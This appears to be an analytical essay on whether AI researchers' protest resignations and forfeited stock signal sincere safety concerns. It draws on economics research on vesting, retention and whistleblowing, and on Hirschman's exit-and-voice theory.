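Executives at AI companies have often warned that AI might kill everyone. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that people often dismiss these warnings as advertising for powerful products or attempts to invite regulation that suits the biggest companies. Listeners need some way to tell researchers who are afraid from those who benefit from sounding afraid.

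Giving up money is one way to show that a warning is sincere, and economists call it a costly signal. The argument is that people who believe a warning have much more reason to give up money to make it than people who don't.

Suppose that resigning in protest costs an amount c. It also brings benefits that don't depend on belief, such as attention and invitations to speak, which are worth B. Someone who believes the warning gets a further benefit, V, from no longer helping to build something dangerous and perhaps persuading others to stop. A person who doesn't believe it will resign only if B is greater than c, and a believer will resign if B + V is greater than c. The resignation therefore separates the two when:

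**B < c < B + V**

If resigning is worth $300,000 (B) to someone who isn't alarmed and $2 million (V) to someone who is, both would resign when it costs nothing, so the public learns nothing from a resignation. At a cost of $1 million, only the alarmed person resigns. At $3 million neither does, and the public gets no warning even though someone inside is alarmed. A higher cost therefore makes protest resignations more convincing but rarer.

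Giving up stock to speak out can be evidence that a researcher is sincere, but people vary, so it isn't proof. For example, a listener might start out thinking that a researcher is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If one in 20 sincere researchers would give up their stock to speak out, compared with one in 200 insincere ones, then a researcher who does so is ten times as likely to be sincere as insincere, and the listener's confidence should rise from 50% to about 91%. If both groups were equally likely to do it, the listener's confidence should stay at 50%.

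Coxon made a related but simpler argument to Mills, that he would "no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the charge of marketing whatever the grant was worth, because a researcher who keeps no shares lacks that motive whether they forfeited $50,000 or $5 million.

### How well the argument fits Coxon

The size of Coxon's loss is not publicly known, so outsiders cannot compare it with the benefits he might have expected from resigning. Those benefits were probably small, since few people had heard of him. He told Hindustan Times that the explosive response surprised him. His current fame is poor evidence of his motives because he could not have counted on it.

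Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher, disputes this account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He argues that Coxon believed in AI doom long before he worked at either company, and that his exit was part of a media strategy by an organised group that shared his views. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Some of them quickly amplified his posts.

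Even if Goertzel is right, his account makes Coxon more likely to be sincere, because Coxon would have held the belief for years, and Goertzel himself concedes that it seems heartfelt. But it weakens the idea that Coxon saw something inside the companies that changed his mind. That criticism has some support, since Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how advanced AI could escape human control, while he was still at school. But he then spent three years making models more capable, and a friend failed to talk him out of working on pretraining. Something seems to have changed by September 2026, which Coxon attributes to the pace of progress and the plans he heard at Anthropic.

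Coxon may also have been able to afford the loss easily. He still holds stock in OpenAI, where he worked for about three years, though he has not said how much. OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold between early 2024 and August 2026, so $500,000 of stock at the early 2024 price would have been worth nearly $5 million when he resigned, ignoring dilution. According to Free Press Journal, he has said that the financial cost barely figured in his decision. If that is because he is already rich, the loss is weaker evidence of his sincerity than it would be for someone with no savings. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had expected to lose at least 85% of his family's wealth.

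He could also expect to find work. He had won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and trained models at two leading companies, and the industry has not shunned him for his warning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported that Coxon said in November he might return to an AI company. If he does, a new stock grant could replace much of what he lost.

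Coxon would have forfeited the same stock if he had moved quietly to another job. His posts after resigning cost him no more, so in principle someone who was leaving anyway could add a dramatic warning without losing anything extra. But a person with an ordinary reason to leave would usually wait two months for the first stock to vest, especially with a listing close. The timing of his resignation is therefore better evidence that he left in protest than the size of his grant. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement was a clearer signal, because he risked money specifically to remain free to criticise the company.

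### No specific wrongdoing

Several journalists complained that Coxon had given the public nothing to act on. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without proof. Ian Krietzberg, of Puck News, said he was not revealing non-public information about either company. Forlini (2026) quotes both in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. She agrees that he should have named projects to stop or laws to pass, but she credits him for giving up the stock. She writes that this protected him from the charge of making millions from the IPO while telling others not to.

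Coxon says he is not a whistleblower because he only said in public what AI researchers say in private, and did not reveal company secrets. A message that Anthropic employees exchanged at the time supports him: "Jacob took the group chat public," one wrote, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*.

A costly signal is evidence of a speaker's sincerity, which matters most when nobody can check what they say. Coxon's main claim was that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleagues could check that, and two senior colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed much of it. Marks added that more senior employees were more concerned. Their statements, which they made without resigning, are better evidence for the claim than anything Coxon gave up.

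His other main claim was a forecast that highly dangerous AI systems could exist by the end of 2027. His sincerity is much weaker evidence for this claim, because people can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief, and those with the most alarming forecasts are the most likely to resign. At a company of about 5,300 people, a few would probably leave in fear even if the typical employee thought the risk was small. The share of employees with the same knowledge who would give up the same money would be more informative, but resignations alone can't show it. The July 2026 letter calling for ways to slow AI development had more than 1,300 signatures from across the leading companies, but signers didn't have to give up any stock.

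Coxon told Mills that he saw no compromise on safety at Anthropic. His silence about details would be weaker evidence that there was no wrongdoing to report, because a specific accusation would also have carried legal risk if he had signed a confidentiality agreement, as most technology employees do. The admission made his story less dramatic, which is a reason to trust the rest of his account.

### The OpenAI shares

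Coxon had more trouble over the stock he kept than over the stock he lost. At a Stanford event on November 9, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether holding OpenAI shares undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" but said he liked money. He accepted that giving them up might help his argument, and said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything.

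A few days later, after ridicule on social media, he pledged the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, which he did not name. The Standard notes that the stake could be worth a large sum if OpenAI goes public in 2027 as planned.

If he keeps this promise, it may cost him far more than his Anthropic grant, but the promise is a weaker signal. He made it under public pressure, when refusing would have damaged his reputation, so someone who cared only about appearances might have done the same. He also can't easily carry it out yet, because OpenAI's shares have no open market.

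Promises to give money away do not distinguish critics from the people they criticise, either. Anthropic's seven co-founders, who are still building the technology, say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many of their employees cannot give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. A researcher among them who wanted to resign now and prove they had no stake left in the company would have to wait or ask the public to trust a promise.

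Coxon's candour at Stanford suggests that he is not carefully managing his image, since someone who had resigned to gain a reputation for self-sacrifice would have had a better answer ready.

### Researchers who left after longer service

Other researchers have resigned from AI companies and publicly criticised them, but news coverage rarely mentions what happened to their stock. Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who left after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested".

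That presumption is only partly reliable. Long-serving employees may forfeit more money than a newcomer who loses all their equity, because of top-up grants and a rising share price. Coxon stood out because he left with no stake in the company, but he did not necessarily lose the most.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026 after three and a half years, having led the drafting of its safety framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. His grants are not public. If an employee with the same length of service had received a single $1 million grant on a four-year schedule, priced at OpenAI's early 2024 valuation of $86 billion, seven-eighths of it would have vested. The last eighth, worth $125,000 at the grant price, would have been worth about $1.2 million at the August 2026 valuation, ignoring dilution. That employee would also have passed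 OpenAI's two-year mark before the October 2025 tender offer, and so could have sold some stock before leaving.

In his resignation essay, Robinson argued that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping planes or reactors safe. Mowshowitz quotes a reader who called the essay the best of its kind because it discussed safety in practical terms. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the critique "substantive" and its core largely correct. Neither the reader nor Achiam mentioned money. Robinson's readers could judge him by his job history and a specific complaint, so they had less need of a financial sacrifice as evidence of his sincerity.

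Alex Turner, who worked on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), announced in July 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind after more than two years. He objected to a deal with the Pentagon that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he had first won more than 250 employees' support for a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight.

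Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes two researchers who resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote of pressure to set aside what matters most and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Hitzig could join a competitor that pays in stock more easily than Coxon could, because she objected to one company's business model, while Coxon objects to the AI race itself.

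The earliest departures in the table came during a wider exodus from OpenAI. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo said that by August 2024 only about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI remained. He thought people were "individually giving up". Goldman names ten others who had left but quotes a public reason from only one, Jan Leike. Anyone who left quietly with unvested stock forfeited it just as the protesters did, but without informing the public.

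| Researcher | Employer and departure | Time there | Stated reason | What is known of their stock | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | About two years | Lost trust that it would act responsibly | Forfeited unvested stock; kept vested stock | 虎嗅网 |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Not given | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Not given | Goldman |
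| William Saunders | OpenAI, by August 2024 | Not given | Not given; later criticised OpenAI's opposition to a California AI safety bill | Not given | Goldman |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Not given | Several connected crises; pressure to set aside what matters most | Not given | Tech Brew |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Not given | Advertising in ChatGPT | Not given | Tech Brew |
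| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, July 2026 | More than two years | Pentagon deal without binding limits | Not given; Google's shares trade publicly | NDTV |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Not given | Wrote later that "we may not survive" the race to build smarter machines | Not given | Hindustan Times |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Four months | Race to self-improving AI | No Anthropic stock vested; kept OpenAI stock | Mills |
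| David Robinson | OpenAI, around October 1, 2026 | Three and a half years | Weak safety culture | Not given | Mowshowitz |

The table covers only people who publicly explained why they resigned or later criticised their employer, so it doesn't show how many others considered leaving and stayed. Coxon and Kokotajlo are the only two whose stock is described, and both spoke about it themselves. Readers therefore can't rank these warnings by how much each person gave up financially to make them.

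Even a known loss can be hard to measure, because the share price may change a lot after the resignation. Anyone who left Anthropic in February 2026 gave up unvested shares whose price more than tripled between April and November. The strength of the resignation as a signal depends on what the person expected to lose when they decided to leave.

Most of the researchers whose next steps are known went to organizations unlikely to pay in valuable stock. Benton joined METR, and Kokotajlo started a group that forecasts how AI will develop. Jeff Wu, however, left OpenAI after six years, joined Anthropic in 2024 and later left Anthropic as well. If he received some of Anthropic's cheap 2024 options and stayed long enough for them to vest, leaving OpenAI may have made him richer than staying would have. There is no public record of what he holds.

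### What former staff told New York Magazine

New York Magazine interviewed Wu, Coxon, Kokotajlo and five other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for a feature published on October 5, 2026. The eight had left in different years and for different reasons, including military contracts and the belief that they could study AI's effects on jobs better from outside.

虎嗅网 covers money only briefly. It repeats the magazine's note that Kokotajlo eventually kept his vested equity, and it warns against treating those who left as saints who gave up their whole fortunes. That warning is fair for most of them, though Kokotajlo had expected to lose his stock.

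The interviews describe losses that the formula for the cost of leaving omits. One person compared leaving an AI company to giving up a nationality. Kokotajlo recalled another researcher telling him that he was nobody now, and asking who would protect him. According to the summary, people who leave also lose their colleagues, computing power and inside information, and may learn about the next advance later than their former coworkers.

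Coxon said that staying at a company was a way of coping with powerlessness, because employees can at least watch the next model being trained. He also described Anthropic staff willingly moving to lower-status jobs that interested them less for the sake of the company's mission. People like that might stay even if all their stock had vested.

Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI, and Miles Brundage, who led its policy research, were also interviewed. Brundage left in 2024 and founded AVERI, which audits AI companies. As an auditor, he may again see how a company makes its decisions, which he could no longer do after leaving OpenAI, and he can criticise the company without risking a stock grant.

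The eight people interviewed can describe what they gave up by leaving, but their accounts can't show how strongly stock keeps others from resigning, because the interviews leave out anyone who stayed for the money or who left and kept quiet. Coxon told the Stanford audience that he was not sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research.

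## Studies of other companies: does unvested stock keep people from quitting or speaking?

Researchers who resign can describe what leaving cost them, but finding out whether stock holds people back requires comparing employees who would lose different amounts by leaving. Economists have made this comparison at ordinary companies and found that unvested stock delays departures. The evidence that it keeps people from reporting misconduct is weaker.

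*On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) argues that companies probably grant options to ordinary employees to keep them from leaving, because replacing and training people is expensive. The options can hardly be meant to make them work for a higher share price, since one ordinary employee has a trivial effect on a firm's value.

### Executives whose options vested early

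One way to test whether unvested options keep people in their jobs is to remove the waiting period and count how many people leave. Many American companies removed it in 2005 and 2006 for accounting reasons. A new rule, FAS 123-R, required them for the first time to record staff stock options as an expense. The rule also applied to older options that had not yet vested, but companies could avoid that expense by letting those options vest immediately.

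*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) covers 723 firms that let stock options vest early. On average, chief executives' options vested 19 months sooner, and a chief executive who left could keep about $0.8 million more in options, roughly a year's stock pay.

Comparing these firms directly with others could mislead, because a firm short of cash might be both keener to protect its profits and more likely to lose its executives. The researchers therefore used the dates when the rule took effect. Firms whose financial year ended between June and December had to decide in 2005, and the others had until 2006. Most firms had chosen their year-end long before, for reasons unrelated to whether the chief executive wanted to leave.

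Departures rose first at firms that sped up vesting in 2005, and a year later at firms that did so in 2006. When the share of options that vested early was one standard deviation larger (a typical difference between firms), the yearly rate of voluntary departures rose from 5% to 21.2% among chief executives and from 8.8% to 21.3% among top executives in general. The chief executives most likely to leave were those who would otherwise have waited longest for their options, and those whose unvested options had gained the most value.

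In an earlier working paper, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015) found evidence against several other explanations. Outside directors, who held little unvested stock, would probably have left more often if the firms had been in trouble, but they did not. Departures rose even among chief executives under 55 and at the most profitable firms, so retirements and dismissals are unlikely to explain the increase.

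The size of the effect is much less certain. The working paper gives two estimates of how much chief executives' departures rise when a firm lets an extra 12% of its outstanding options vest early: 1.7 percentage points from a plain comparison of firms, and 13.1 from the method using the deadlines. The average firm that used the exemption let about a third of its outstanding options vest early, so the larger estimate implies that more than 40% of these firms' chief executives left within a year. The observed departure rate started near 6% and more than doubled, which is closer to what the smaller estimate implies. The researchers think the larger estimate probably applies only to firms that acted because of the deadline, so it is a poor guide to companies in general.

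They also mention Angela Ahrendts, the head of the fashion company Burberry, who announced in 2013 that she was leaving for Apple. She stayed for almost another year, until an £8 million stock grant had vested.

### Ordinary staff and broad option grants

*The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) tracked staff turnover at firms that gave options to a wide range of employees. It followed individual workplaces before and after a large grant, whose options typically vested within three years.

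While the options were vesting, annual turnover was lower by about 2% of the workforce. (The researchers' summary gives the quarterly fall as 0.005%, which must be a slip for 0.5%, because four quarters at 0.5% make 2%.) In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested in full, turnover rose above its usual level, reversing 87% of the earlier reduction.

At a firm with 1,000 employees, that would mean about 60 fewer departures over the first three years and about 52 more in the fourth. The grant would have kept only eight people beyond the four years, and the researchers conclude that such grants delay departures without preventing them.

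Turnover fell only if the stock market had done well since the grant. This suggests that the grants caused the drop, because options are worth little after the market falls and give employees little reason to stay. In the 2014 working-paper version of *The Option To Quit*, the effect was also larger at market leaders, which include firms that investors value highly compared with their competitors.

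Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, measured the delay using records of individual employees whose vesting dates fell partly at random. Option owners were 88% to 239% more likely to quit shortly after a vesting date, which would raise a monthly quit rate of 1% to between 1.9% and 3.4%. Gong and colleagues estimate that people had put off leaving by three to five months. The increase appeared only in voluntary departures and was larger when the options were worth more.

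Retention grants show a similar pattern. FW Cook (2021), a pay consultancy, studied special awards to senior executives at companies that had changed their chief executive. Executives who received an award tended to leave three or five years later, in line with common vesting schedules, while those who received none most often left within the first year. FW Cook has a commercial interest in these awards because it sells advice on them. Companies also probably give them to the people they most want to keep, so the awards may not explain the whole difference.

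If OpenAI's staff behave the same way, departures among those who received its August 2025 bonuses should rise after the final payment, in about the summer of 2027. OpenAI hopes to list its shares in the first half of that year, which could also prompt departures. *Going Entrepreneurial?*, a 2017 working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau, found that employees were more likely to leave for startups after their company went public, but no more likely to leave for established firms. The paper's explanation is that the listing made staff with stock grants wealthier and so better able to bear the risk of a startup. That wealth may also make them better able to bear the risk of a job at a non-profit.

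### When other people leave

These studies treat each person's decision separately, but one departure can affect the next. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) is a mathematical model, without data, in which losing skilled staff damages a firm's prospects and so gives others a reason to leave. In the model, vesting stock can slow this because the remaining staff get more when colleagues leave.

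Suppose a company has 100 shares and departing employees forfeit ten of them. Someone who holds one share now owns 1/90 of the company instead of 1/100, and is better off unless the departures cut the company's value by more than 10%. At Anthropic, with billions of shares, one resignation makes no visible difference to anyone's stake. The effect would matter only if a large part of the staff left together.

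In the study of early vesting, firms that lost an executive then raised the pay of those who remained by 11% on average, compared with similar firms that lost nobody. OpenAI's bonuses after Meta's hiring campaign fit the same pattern. If an AI company responded to protest resignations this way, the resignations would make it more expensive for the remaining employees to leave.

### Stock options and silence about false accounts

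Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether stock options discourage employees from exposing fraud. Overstated profits push up the share price, so employees with options gain as long as the fraud stays hidden.

The study used shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011 to identify firms accused of misreporting their accounts. The sample had 784 cases at 663 firms, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). The comparison group was all firms in a standard database of executive pay that faced no such accusation. The figures in the table come from a summary by Posner (2016).

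| Firms and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all company shares |
|---|---|
| Firms not accused of misreporting | 1.62% |
| Accused firms, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused firms, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused firms, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Accused firms with a whistleblower, during the misreporting | 1.37% |
| Accused firms without a whistleblower, during the misreporting | 2.44% |

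Firms without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than firms with one. Their staff also held more in total, with options over 6.14% of the company's shares against 3.47%. (The last two rows of the table must come from a slightly different sample, since no mixture of 1.37% and 2.44% can average 2.49%.)

Call and colleagues see this as a sign that managers use options to buy silence. Rajgopal went further in the university's press release, saying that "even a small increase in stock-based incentives" can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing. In the paper, he and his colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see why individual employees spoke up or kept quiet, and they describe their evidence as "circumstantial".

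Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, agreed that the evidence was circumstantial and found it "puzzling in several respects". One reason for doubt is that the accused firms already granted more options than other firms before any misreporting began. If the other firms' average stayed at 1.62%, nearly two-thirds of the difference existed before the misreporting. Another is that false profits make a company's stock look attractive, so employees may have gladly accepted options that managers granted with no intention of silencing them.

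The sample also leaves out any fraud that never led to a lawsuit. If options kept everyone quiet about fraud at some firms, those firms could be in the comparison group, and the study would understate the effect.

Even if options discourage employees from reporting fraud, they may affect warnings about AI safety differently. Exposing fraud lowers the share price, but a warning about AI risk seldom does. The larger risk for a researcher is being fired and losing her unvested stock. Call and colleagues could not examine vesting, so their results don't show how strongly that risk keeps people quiet.

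### Experiments on reporting fraud

Experiments can vary the vesting date directly. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson gave 211 participants a hypothetical case of fraud. In it, some participants had options about to vest, and others had a long wait. The options were valuable for some participants and worthless at the current share price for others.

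Among participants close to vesting, those with valuable options were more willing to report the fraud than those with worthless ones. Among participants with a long wait, those with worthless options were more willing. If money at stake simply kept people quiet, participants with valuable options about to vest should have been the least willing to report.

Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with something to lose want to stop a fraud before it ruins the company. They also found a less flattering explanation, since half of the option holders in the study said they would sell their stock if they could after discovering a fraud, which would be illegal insider trading. Staff at a private AI company could mostly sell only during a tender offer. The paper is an unfinished draft, and people may not respond to a real fraud the way they say they would to an imagined one.

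According to Scheetz and colleagues, *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) found that managers were less willing to blow the whistle when their stock was unrestricted than when it was restricted, meaning that they could not yet sell it freely. This is some evidence that stock with conditions attached is not always the most effective at keeping people quiet. Managers who can sell now may worry more about the near-term share price than those who must wait years.

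Money can also encourage people to speak. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (*Motivating Whistleblowers*, 2017) found that financial rewards made participants significantly more likely to report law-breaking. The rewards did little to weaken other motives, such as wanting people's approval.

### How far the results apply to AI researchers

Unvested stock probably has some effect on quitting at AI companies, since studies of executives and of ordinary staff, using different methods, all find that people respond to vesting. Senior AI researchers resemble both groups. They are paid like executives, but as with most ordinary staff, one person's departure rarely changes the company's value.

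Two of the findings suggest the effect could be stronger at AI companies. Options held people back most when they had gained value, and Anthropic's share price more than tripled between April and November 2026. Many AI employees also hold RSUs, which, unlike options, still give people a reason to stay after the price falls.

However, the sums at AI companies are so large that these results can't simply be scaled up. A second $5 million matters less to most people than the first. Someone who has already sold $10 million of stock may care little about the next instalment, while a recent hire with a mortgage may care a great deal. The studies of ordinary staff include few people in either position with amounts close to these.

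People who quit over safety may also respond to money differently from people who quit for a better job. Someone who thinks her work endangers the public has a reason to leave that a pay rise doesn't remove, so the same amount of stock should keep fewer people like her from quitting. But she also tends to have a worse offer waiting. Executives who were poached after their options vested early almost doubled their yearly pay, from $2.5 million to $4.6 million, while a researcher who leaves for a non-profit usually takes a pay cut as well as losing her stock. These two differences have opposite effects on how well stock keeps people from quitting, and none of the studies measures either for protest resignations.

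A delay of a few months matters little when someone is changing jobs, but it can defeat the purpose of a protest. If a researcher believes that her company will release a dangerous model in six weeks, and she waits four months for a vesting date, she can criticise the release only after it has happened. Coxon left even though he would have had to wait only two months for his first Anthropic stock, less than the typical delay that Gong and colleagues found.

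How long people wait also depends on the vesting schedule. A cliff or a quarterly bonus gives employees an obvious date to wait for. Monthly vesting with regular top-up grants doesn't, so they may put off resigning month after month instead of leaving in large numbers at once. Aldatmaz and colleagues found that departures caught up once options had vested, but an AI researcher with overlapping grants may never reach a point when all of them have vested.

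### The people missing from a list of resignations

A list of researchers who resigned in protest, like the earlier one for 2024 to 2026, includes only people who left, so it can't show how many others stayed because of their stock.

Resignation counts don't show how many people stayed because of their stock. Suppose 40 researchers at one company are so worried that they would resign if it cost them nothing, but 37 stay to keep their stock and three resign. At a second company, only four are that worried. One stays for the stock and three resign. Outsiders see three resignations at each company, but stock prevented 37 more at the first and one more at the second.

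The people on the list are also a misleading sample of those who thought about leaving. People who care little about money are more likely to resign, so asking those who left how much money mattered will produce too many answers like that of Coxon, who said it barely figured in his decision. Someone who waited for a big vesting date and then quit appears on the list as having given up very little, even though the stock delayed her resignation for months.

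An increase in protest resignations would not prove that unvested stock no longer kept people from quitting, either. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so protest resignations could rise even if each worried employee had become less likely to leave. Alarm about AI also seems to have spread during 2026, which would add resignations whatever the stock was worth.

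The study of early vesting gives a rough idea of how many people such a list can miss. Before the accounting rule, about 5% of chief executives left voluntarily each year, and a list of their names would not have shown how many others wanted to leave. After options vested early, the estimated rate rose to about 21%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that for every chief executive who left in an ordinary year, about three others wanted to leave but stayed. The true ratio is probably lower, because the larger estimate has the weaknesses described earlier and because some of those who left may have been waiting for several years. Still, some chief executives had wanted to leave and stayed, and this became visible only when leaving meant giving up less money.

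OpenAI's changes to its vesting rules would allow a similar test. In April 2025 it shortened the cliff from twelve months to six. If the new rule applied only to people who joined after the change, those hired shortly before and shortly after it would have done similar work in the same market, but only the earlier group would have lost all their stock by leaving between their sixth and twelfth months. More departures in that period among the later group would suggest that the old cliff had kept people from quitting. OpenAI would have to compare its staff records with exit interviews to learn whether any of the extra leavers had objected to its conduct, though people often give polite reasons in those interviews.

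### Asking people who stayed

A survey of current staff could reach the people missing from the list. None of the researchers above questioned employees of AI companies, and New York Magazine's October 2026 interviews were with people who had already left. The July 2026 letter came from employees who wanted ways to slow AI development, but it doesn't show how many of them would have resigned if their stock had been safe.

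Asking staff "Are you staying for the money?" would probably produce too few honest answers, because a yes is embarrassing to admit. A better survey would randomly split staff into two groups. It would ask one group how likely they were to resign over safety in the next year under their present terms, and the other how likely they would be to do so if all their stock had vested that morning. The difference between the average answers would estimate how much unvested stock discourages them from resigning over safety, without anyone having to admit to it.

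The answers would still be guesses about a hypothetical situation. Employees would also need to trust that their employer could not identify them. That would be hard if OpenAI ran the survey itself, because its security staff asked researchers to unlock their personal phones in September 2026. An outside body could run the survey and publish only totals. It would need to include many people from each company so that a few very worried or very rich employees did not determine the result.

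## Leaving in protest or staying to object

Employees who stay for their stock can still object from inside the company. But managers pay more attention to people who might leave, so stock that keeps employees from resigning may also make their objections easier to ignore. Albert Hirschman explained in 1970 why the threat of leaving gives objections more weight, using railways and governments as examples.

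### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways. They were losing freight to lorries, and he would have expected competition to improve them, but they stayed as bad as ever. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch. Their departure spared the managers most of the criticism, and public money covered the losses. In the same way, a company that loses its most worried researchers keeps the ones least likely to complain.

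Hirschman argued that objections work best when managers know the objector could leave, even if nobody mentions it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, sees this at AI companies. He thinks public criticism has changed their behaviour partly because they are scared that their own staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people.

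Some organisations impose severe penalties on members who leave, such as the loss of income or friendships. Hirschman pointed out that members who fear such a penalty avoid even hinting that they might leave, which protects the organisation from the threat of exit as well as from exit itself. Losing unvested stock is a much milder penalty, but it has the same kind of effect.

Researchers with large unvested grants may object more often than those who could easily take another job, because people who can't leave can respond only by complaining. But the company has less reason to act on their objections, since they are unlikely to resign.

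### What stock does to a threat

Suppose some employees say they will resign unless the company makes a concession. Managers who care only about the cost should give way when:

**q × n × L > K**

- **q** is the share of these employees who the managers think would really leave.
- **n** is the number making the threat.
- **L** is what it costs the company to lose each of them.
- **K** is what the concession costs.

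For example, 20 researchers might threaten to resign unless the company delays a release. Each departure would cost the company $10 million, and the delay would cost it $60 million. One researcher acting alone would fail to win the delay, because even a certain loss of $10 million is less than $60 million. Faced with 20 threats, the company should agree if it expects more than six of the researchers to leave.

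If the researchers have little unvested stock, the managers might expect half of them to leave, an expected loss of $100 million. They therefore delay the release, and nobody resigns. But if each researcher would lose $3 million by leaving, as in the earlier example after the share price tripled, the managers might expect only a fifth to leave. The expected loss is then $40 million, so the managers refuse to delay the release, and four people resign.

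Outsiders would see four resignations at the company where stock discourages people from resigning and none at the company where it doesn't, which is another reason not to judge the effect of stock by counting resignations.

Managers seldom make this calculation explicitly, and they may give way because they agree with the objection. Losing a whole team does more damage than losing the same number of people from different teams, so L probably rises as more people join the threat.

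### Officials who did not resign

Hirschman was struck by how few senior American officials resigned in protest over the Vietnam War, although several opposed it privately. He drew on an account by James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in President Lyndon Johnson's White House. Thomson described officials who kept quiet about one decision to keep their influence over the next. Johnson's circle also let a few known doubters, such as Under Secretary of State George Ball, argue against the war at meetings, which reassured everyone that they had heard the other side.

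Hirschman thought the arrangement took away the doubters' power. Their colleagues knew in advance what they would say and could be confident that they would stay, so the doubters had in effect given up the threat to resign. Ball left in 1966 without a public protest.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* attributes the reluctance of American officials to resign over the Vietnam War partly to the size of the stakes. When an organisation can do enormous harm, even slight influence over it seems worth keeping. As its conduct gets worse, its worried members become more convinced that they must stay to prevent something worse still, so the time to leave never comes. A safety researcher who believes her company might cause a catastrophe could reason the same way. She could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her resign and giving the list to a friend.

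Hirschman also noticed that leaving doesn't protect people from a harm that affects everyone. A customer who switches from a bad railway no longer suffers from its service, but Coxon is in as much danger from advanced AI as he was when he worked at Anthropic. So people like him must judge whether objecting from inside or from outside will do more good.

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior American officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970 and found that more than nine in ten left without public protest. They contrasted these officials with British ministers, who keep their seats in Parliament when they resign from the government, can explain their decision there, and may well return to office. An American official who protests loses both job and platform and seldom gets another senior post.

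Their comparison suggests that what happens to people after they resign affects how many resign openly. British ministers who resign usually keep their seats in Parliament, and a researcher is in a similar position if her next employer matches the unvested stock she gives up.

### The threat to leave OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's staff once jointly threatened to resign, and the threat worked within two days. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman to lead a new AI research group. On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the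 directors who had dismissed Altman.

The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, then said publicly that they could have roles with matching pay, but he did not explain how Microsoft would value their PPUs. If Microsoft had matched everything, N in the formula for the cost of leaving would have risen to cover U, and the researcher in the earlier example would have lost nothing by resigning, rather than $3 million.

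The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy staff shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee hoping to sell $1 million of stock could have ended up with shares worth about a third of that, or with no buyer. If the staff had left, their vested PPUs might have become nearly worthless, but the chaos at the company had already put those PPUs at risk.

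The employees never had to carry out their threat to leave. The board agreed late on Tuesday to bring Altman back, and most of the directors left. Business Insider later reported that many employees had not wanted to work at Microsoft, so fewer might have left than signed the letter. But the board could not risk testing the threat, because losing even half the staff would have crippled the company.

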